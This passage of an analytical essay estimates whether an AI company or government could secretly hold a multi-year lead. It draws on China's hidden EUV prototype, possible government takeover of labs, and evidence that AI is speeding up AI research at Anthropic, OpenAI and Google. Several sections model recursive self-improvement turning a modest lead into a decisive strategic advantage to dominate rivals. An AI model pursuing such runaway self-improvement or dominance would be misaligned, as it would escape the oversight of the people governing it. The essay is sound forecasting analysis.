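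Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He is right that Americans should not assume they have the best of everything, but a Chinese lead would require Chinese developers to hold models back for much longer than American developers do. Chinese developers surely have unreleased models, but so do American developers. If both hold back their best models for about the same time, the American lead in internal models is the same as the lead in released ones, which was five to eight months for most of 2026.

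### The prototype in Shenzhen

A Chinese state programme recently kept a major technical advance secret. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in Shenzhen had finished a working prototype of an EUV machine early that year.

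The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom were given identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. Huawei coordinated companies and institutes with thousands of engineers across the country, and kept its own teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the project. Some employees slept on site during the week. About 100 recent graduates took apart lithography machines and reassembled the parts while cameras filmed their desks. Other components came from old machines and second-hand dealers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer.

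The prototype stayed secret from the public for most of 2025. In April, when it was probably already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. But outsiders had many clues to the wider effort. Huawei's recruiters had approached ASML staff since at least 2020, a Chinese institute was openly offering unlimited salaries to lithography researchers, and a former ASML manager's team had filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months. Outsiders knew what China wanted to build but misjudged its progress, as they had with the Soviet bomb.

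Analysts had not missed a Chinese lead, however. The prototype could generate the right light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to reach that stage by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its machines produced the first commercial chips in 2019. China was therefore about 24 years behind at the prototype stage and will be at least nine years behind at the chip-making stage. If analysts had expected China to need another decade and it succeeded in 2030, they would be wrong by about five years, but China would still be far behind. A later Reuters report again described the machine as years from production.

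Progress in catching up is easier to hide than a lead. The Shenzhen team knew that EUV lithography worked, and it could hire people who had built the original machines and buy parts of them. A team ahead of everyone else has no finished product to copy and no former employees of the leader to hire. It has to run its own experiments to find out which ideas fail. For AI this means large training runs, and China has too few chips to waste on runs that fail.

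The Shenzhen project shows that a state can keep thousands of engineers fairly quiet for several years. If China secretly began mass production with its own EUV machines, estimates of its chip supply would become too low. On the project's own timetable, mass production could not begin before 2028.

### If a government took over the companies' work

The strongest case for a government lead is that, in a crisis, the government could take over the leading companies' chips, models and staff. It could not quickly build a rival to these companies, but a takeover would give it their lead. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the core American research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure location sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

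Suppose the US government merged three equally large developers into one project. At the growth rates used above, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 12, so tripling the compute would be worth about five months. The merger would also remove the project's closest rivals, leaving Chinese developers, which are five to eight months behind, as the nearest competitors. The project could soon be roughly 10 to 13 months ahead of anyone else, and further ahead if pooling the three companies' secret methods helped. Moving the staff and excluding foreign researchers would shorten that lead.

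China could gain from the same step, but it would start from behind. If its government assembled ten times as much compute as the country's leading developer uses, Chinese models would advance by about 11 months. That would put them three to six months ahead of the best released American models and about level with American companies' unreleased ones.

A takeover would be hard to hide. In the United States, new models would stop appearing, cloud customers would lose capacity, and well-known researchers would give up their public roles. A listed company such as Anthropic could hardly lose control of its main business without telling its shareholders. In China, the first sign would probably be companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek all ceasing to publish models and papers at about the same time. Outsiders would know within weeks that something had happened, though perhaps not how capable the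 new project's models were.

Governments have usually armed themselves without taking over whole industries. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but they buy these from ordinary suppliers and keep secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. AI may follow the same pattern. An agency could buy a company's model, train it further on classified data and connect it to secret tools. This would take perhaps a few thousand chips and a few dozen specialists, and no competitor would have the same data.

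This is the most plausible form of government lead, and it could last for years in a narrow task such as analysing intercepted signals or finding flaws in a particular kind of software. It would not make the agency better than the companies at mathematics or AI research. Outsiders might learn of a system for analysing signals only from a leak, but they could notice one for finding software flaws sooner, through unexplained break-ins or a sudden run of repairs to flaws that no known researcher had reported.

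## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Pooling three companies' chips would put a government project about five months further ahead. AI that does AI research might put a company even further ahead than that without extra chips. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research may progress faster than rivals without it, so keeping the model secret for a few months could hide a lead that would once have taken years to build.

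A lead is far easier to keep secret for a short time than for a long one, so the strong form of the claim is much more plausible if "years ahead" means years of progress rather than calendar years.

### Calendar lead and capability lead

A developer's calendar lead is the rival gap for its best current model. Its capability lead is how much more capable that model is than its rival's, measured in years of progress at the old rate, which is the rate at which capabilities rose before AI did much of the research. If both developers progress at the old rate, a six-month calendar lead is also a six-month capability lead.

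Suppose a leader starts half a year of progress ahead, and its new internal model immediately doubles the leader's rate of progress. The table compares a follower that never speeds up with one that doubles its rate six months later. Figures are in years of progress at the old rate, counted from the follower's starting point.

| Time | Leader | Follower at the old rate | Gap | Follower that doubles its speed | Gap |
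|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

If the follower never speeds up, the gap after one year is 1.5 years of progress at the old rate, and it keeps growing. The follower will need another 18 months to reach the leader's current position, although the leader passed the follower's position only nine months earlier. Most published gaps are measured backward in time, so they would show nine months.

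If the follower doubles its speed after six months, the gap settles at one year of old-rate progress. It is still six months on the calendar, because the follower now makes a year of old-rate progress every six months. At the moment it speeds up, the follower has just reached the capability that allowed the leader to do so. Whenever a developer's speed depends only on the quality of its own models, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader after a fixed delay. The calendar lead then stays constant, and

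capability lead = calendar lead × average speed

where the speed is the leader's, as a multiple of the old rate, over the most recent stretch of time as long as the calendar lead.

Releasing the model shortens the lead. If the leader sold its model after three months and the follower's speed doubled at once, the capability lead would stop growing at nine months of old-rate progress. The follower would then need four and a half months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader's calendar lead would be shorter than it was at the start. A company that relies on its model for a research advantage has a reason to keep holding it back.

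### How much faster Anthropic is moving

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that, to count as a doubling, the company's capabilities must be improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI, as opposed to growth in compute, must be a plausible cause of the increase.

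In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had finished its share instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace of research at this level of automation, AI must also speed up the work that people lead.

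Claude has also improved at choosing what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of Claude's decisions at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude did at least as well as the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the non-profit access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Some specialists had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood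 Research, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The published part of METR's case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 and makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue this. Outsiders who judged Anthropic by its products could therefore have missed the acceleration, so the perception gap may have grown as the company sped up.

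METR's conclusion is still hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". If that is accurate, Anthropic has secrets about its methods that could help its competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain.

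Staff impressions are weaker evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But in a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) cited research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, and recommended a bigger sample and more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

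### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

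Hours of agent work do not directly measure research speed, because an agent can spend a day on something useless. In more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but they had much more compute to run them on. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind all these measures. It gave no estimate like METR's of how much faster its models were improving.

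*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying the day before that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while customers could not use it. He said his team had become so productive that it brought some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to the company's next developer conference. Taken literally, this means that work he had expected to take about nine months would take about three. But he was describing only some of his product plans, probably the ones that had gained most, and faster software development need not improve models equally fast.

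By the time Astra reached outsiders, OpenAI already had a better model. On 8 September, five days after the first selected organisations got access to Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited a next-generation model that was "significantly more capable" than Astra, running as a group of roughly 10,000 agents. Liberty points out that when competitors get one generation of a model, the leader may already be using the next, although the timing does not show that Astra helped to build its successor.

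Evidence from Google is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but noted that AI was automating some of the work while people remained involved. That same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company's AI development was accelerating and that its models were helping to build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Business Insider article. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which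 then help to build the next ones.

These statements may be compatible. "End-to-end" covers the whole path from idea to finished model, and faster coding shortens it only slightly if training runs and testing take as long as before. The speed-up may also have grown between October and late November. But a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in an interview. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment.

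OpenAI has almost certainly sped up as well. If it had been level with Anthropic in October 2025 and kept to the old rate while Anthropic went twice as fast, by September 2026 it would have been behind by about 11 months of progress at the old rate. Instead, it released Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Even if OpenAI was exaggerating, an 11-month gap would have been hard to hide from customers.

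### From a modest head start to a decisive one

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that faster progress could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo reasoned that at some points in history, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its rivals' could have overpowered them. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be equivalent to 30 years at the old rate. At a hundred times the old rate, a lead of less than four months would be enough. Projects have kept leads of months or years before, so a project would not need unusual secrecy to gain this advantage.

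The argument holds even if the follower also automates its research. Suppose a leader progresses at twice the old rate for six months, four times the old rate for the next six, and eight times for the six after that, while a follower goes through the same stages six months later. The follower stays six months behind on the calendar, but the capability gap grows from one year of progress at the old rate at the end of the first stage to two years at the end of the second and four at the end of the third.

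In a passage of its August report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic considers an even faster change, in which automated research multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the methods. If it normally grows twelvefold a year, as the earlier estimates for a government project assumed, this increase equals 2.8 to 9.3 years of progress at the normal rate. The low end is close to the top of METR's range for Anthropic's present speed.

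Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's estimates of how much research Claude leads and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such extrapolations rest on about a year of data. Naam (2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but he wrote it six weeks before METR published its finding. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in 2025, and the academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the employees of leading companies were.

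Kokotajlo's historical comparison also has a weak point, because a company 30 years ahead differs from a country 30 years ahead. A modern aircraft manufacturer sent back to the 1990s would lack many of the materials and parts it buys from others, and might be able to build little that was new. Similarly, an AI company could have software 30 years ahead and still depend on present-day chips, factories and power stations. It would also need time to put its discoveries to military use, and others could steal them in the meantime. But AI has far more uses than an aircraft, and the analogy matters less for a claim that a company is secretly ahead in AI than for a claim that it could dominate the world.

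### Compute and harder ideas

Research may speed up less than one would expect from the number of AI workers, because it also depends on chips. Cotra divides progress into two sources, more compute for training and better methods. AI workers directly speed up only the methods. If the two sources initially contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

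Finding better methods takes labour and also compute for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that these two inputs are equally important, so that making methods improve three times as fast without extra compute requires nine times the labour. For an overall speed s, measured as a multiple of the old rate, the required increase in labour is

labour = (2s − 1)²

Tripling the overall speed would require 25 times the labour, and quadrupling it would require 49 times. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption of equal importance, but they show why each further increase could be harder than the last. The labour multiples also refer to people thinking and working that many times faster. Hiring nine times as many researchers would achieve less, because people in large teams get in one another's way.

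OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were an unplanned test of whether chips are scarce. After 7 August the company allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments. Over the following week, in the experiments OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by moving chips to other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. If so, a model that proposes more experiments will mainly add to the backlog, unless it is also better at choosing which ones to run.

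Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a developer needs ever more labour to keep its new speed. Companies used to meet this need by hiring more people and buying more chips, but AI now has to supply the additional labour. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the present increase in labour to about ten times, close to the staff's own figure of 12. She also considers much higher or lower values plausible, so the two estimates agree less closely than they appear to.

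According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further. This counts against the view that compute has already capped the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and finding no limit at twice the old rate is only weak evidence that there is none at five times.

### Rivals with their own AI, and the price of keeping quiet

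Rivals can automate their research with models of their own or with models they buy. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Each time the leader releases a model, its competitors gain some of the research speedup that the leader got from it. If one company develops three generations of models, a competitor could even buy access to the third and use it to build a fourth, without having paid to develop the first two.

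A leader can limit what it sells, as Anthropic does with its filters for Fable 5, but this protects a capability lead only if no rival has a comparable model. If a competitor sells a model almost as good, a company that withholds its best research model gives up revenue and gains very little time. Theft is another risk, since a rival with stolen weights could immediately run its own automated researchers if it had the chips.

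The revenue matters because it pays for compute. If each year compute normally grows fourfold and methods become three times as effective, better methods account for about 44 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale. A company that stopped buying chips would have to improve its methods 2.3 times as fast to keep the same overall pace. It could keep selling older models, but customers would leave once competitors had better ones.

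Agents also use chips that could otherwise serve customers. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the top 10% use more than $7,000. Each agent therefore has to be worth more to the company's research than the sales the company gives up to run it. A rich company can afford this more easily than a small secret project can, so automated research is more likely to extend an existing leader's advantage than to create an unknown leader.

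### The speed-up needed for a multi-year lead

Only the difference in speed between a leader and its rivals adds to a capability lead. If the leader starts g years of old-rate progress ahead, and H is the length of the holdback in years, it will reach a capability lead of G years by the end of the holdback if its average speed is

s = r + (G − g) / H

where r is the rivals' average speed. Both speeds are multiples of the old rate. The next table assumes that the leader starts four months ahead, at the upper end of the usual gap between leading American companies.

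| Holdback | Two-year lead, rivals at the old rate | Two-year lead, rivals at twice the old rate | Three-year lead, rivals at the old rate | Three-year lead, rivals at twice the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.7 times | 8.7 times | 11.7 times | 12.7 times |
| 6 months | 4.3 times | 5.3 times | 6.3 times | 7.3 times |
| 12 months | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.7 times |

METR's central estimate, a doubling of speed, is well short of what a multi-year lead would require. Over a six-month holdback, it would extend a four-month lead to ten months if rivals stayed at the old rate, and would add nothing if they had also doubled their speed. Even the top of METR's range would extend the lead to only 16 months. The gains in known cases would be smaller. For example, doubling Anthropic's speed during the six weeks when Mythos Preview was secret would have added only six weeks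 of old-rate progress.

To gain a two-year capability lead within six months, a company would need a speed-up of four to five times that its rivals did not share. In Cotra's simple model, progressing at 4.3 times the old rate requires nearly 60 times the labour, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. That is far beyond anything the companies have reported, but their reports describe the recent past. METR's figure is an average over about a year, so if Anthropic was still accelerating, its speed in October was higher than that average.

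Holding models back for longer would lower the speed needed for a two-year lead. If safety concerns kept a model internal for a year, 2.7 times the old rate would be enough against rivals who had not sped up, and that is within METR's range. If rivals had also doubled their speed, the developer would need 3.7 times the old rate, which is above the range. An estimate for Anthropic alone therefore cannot show whether its lead over rivals is growing. METR also has an agreement to assess OpenAI, and a matching measurement there would tell us more about a hidden lead than a more precise one at Anthropic.
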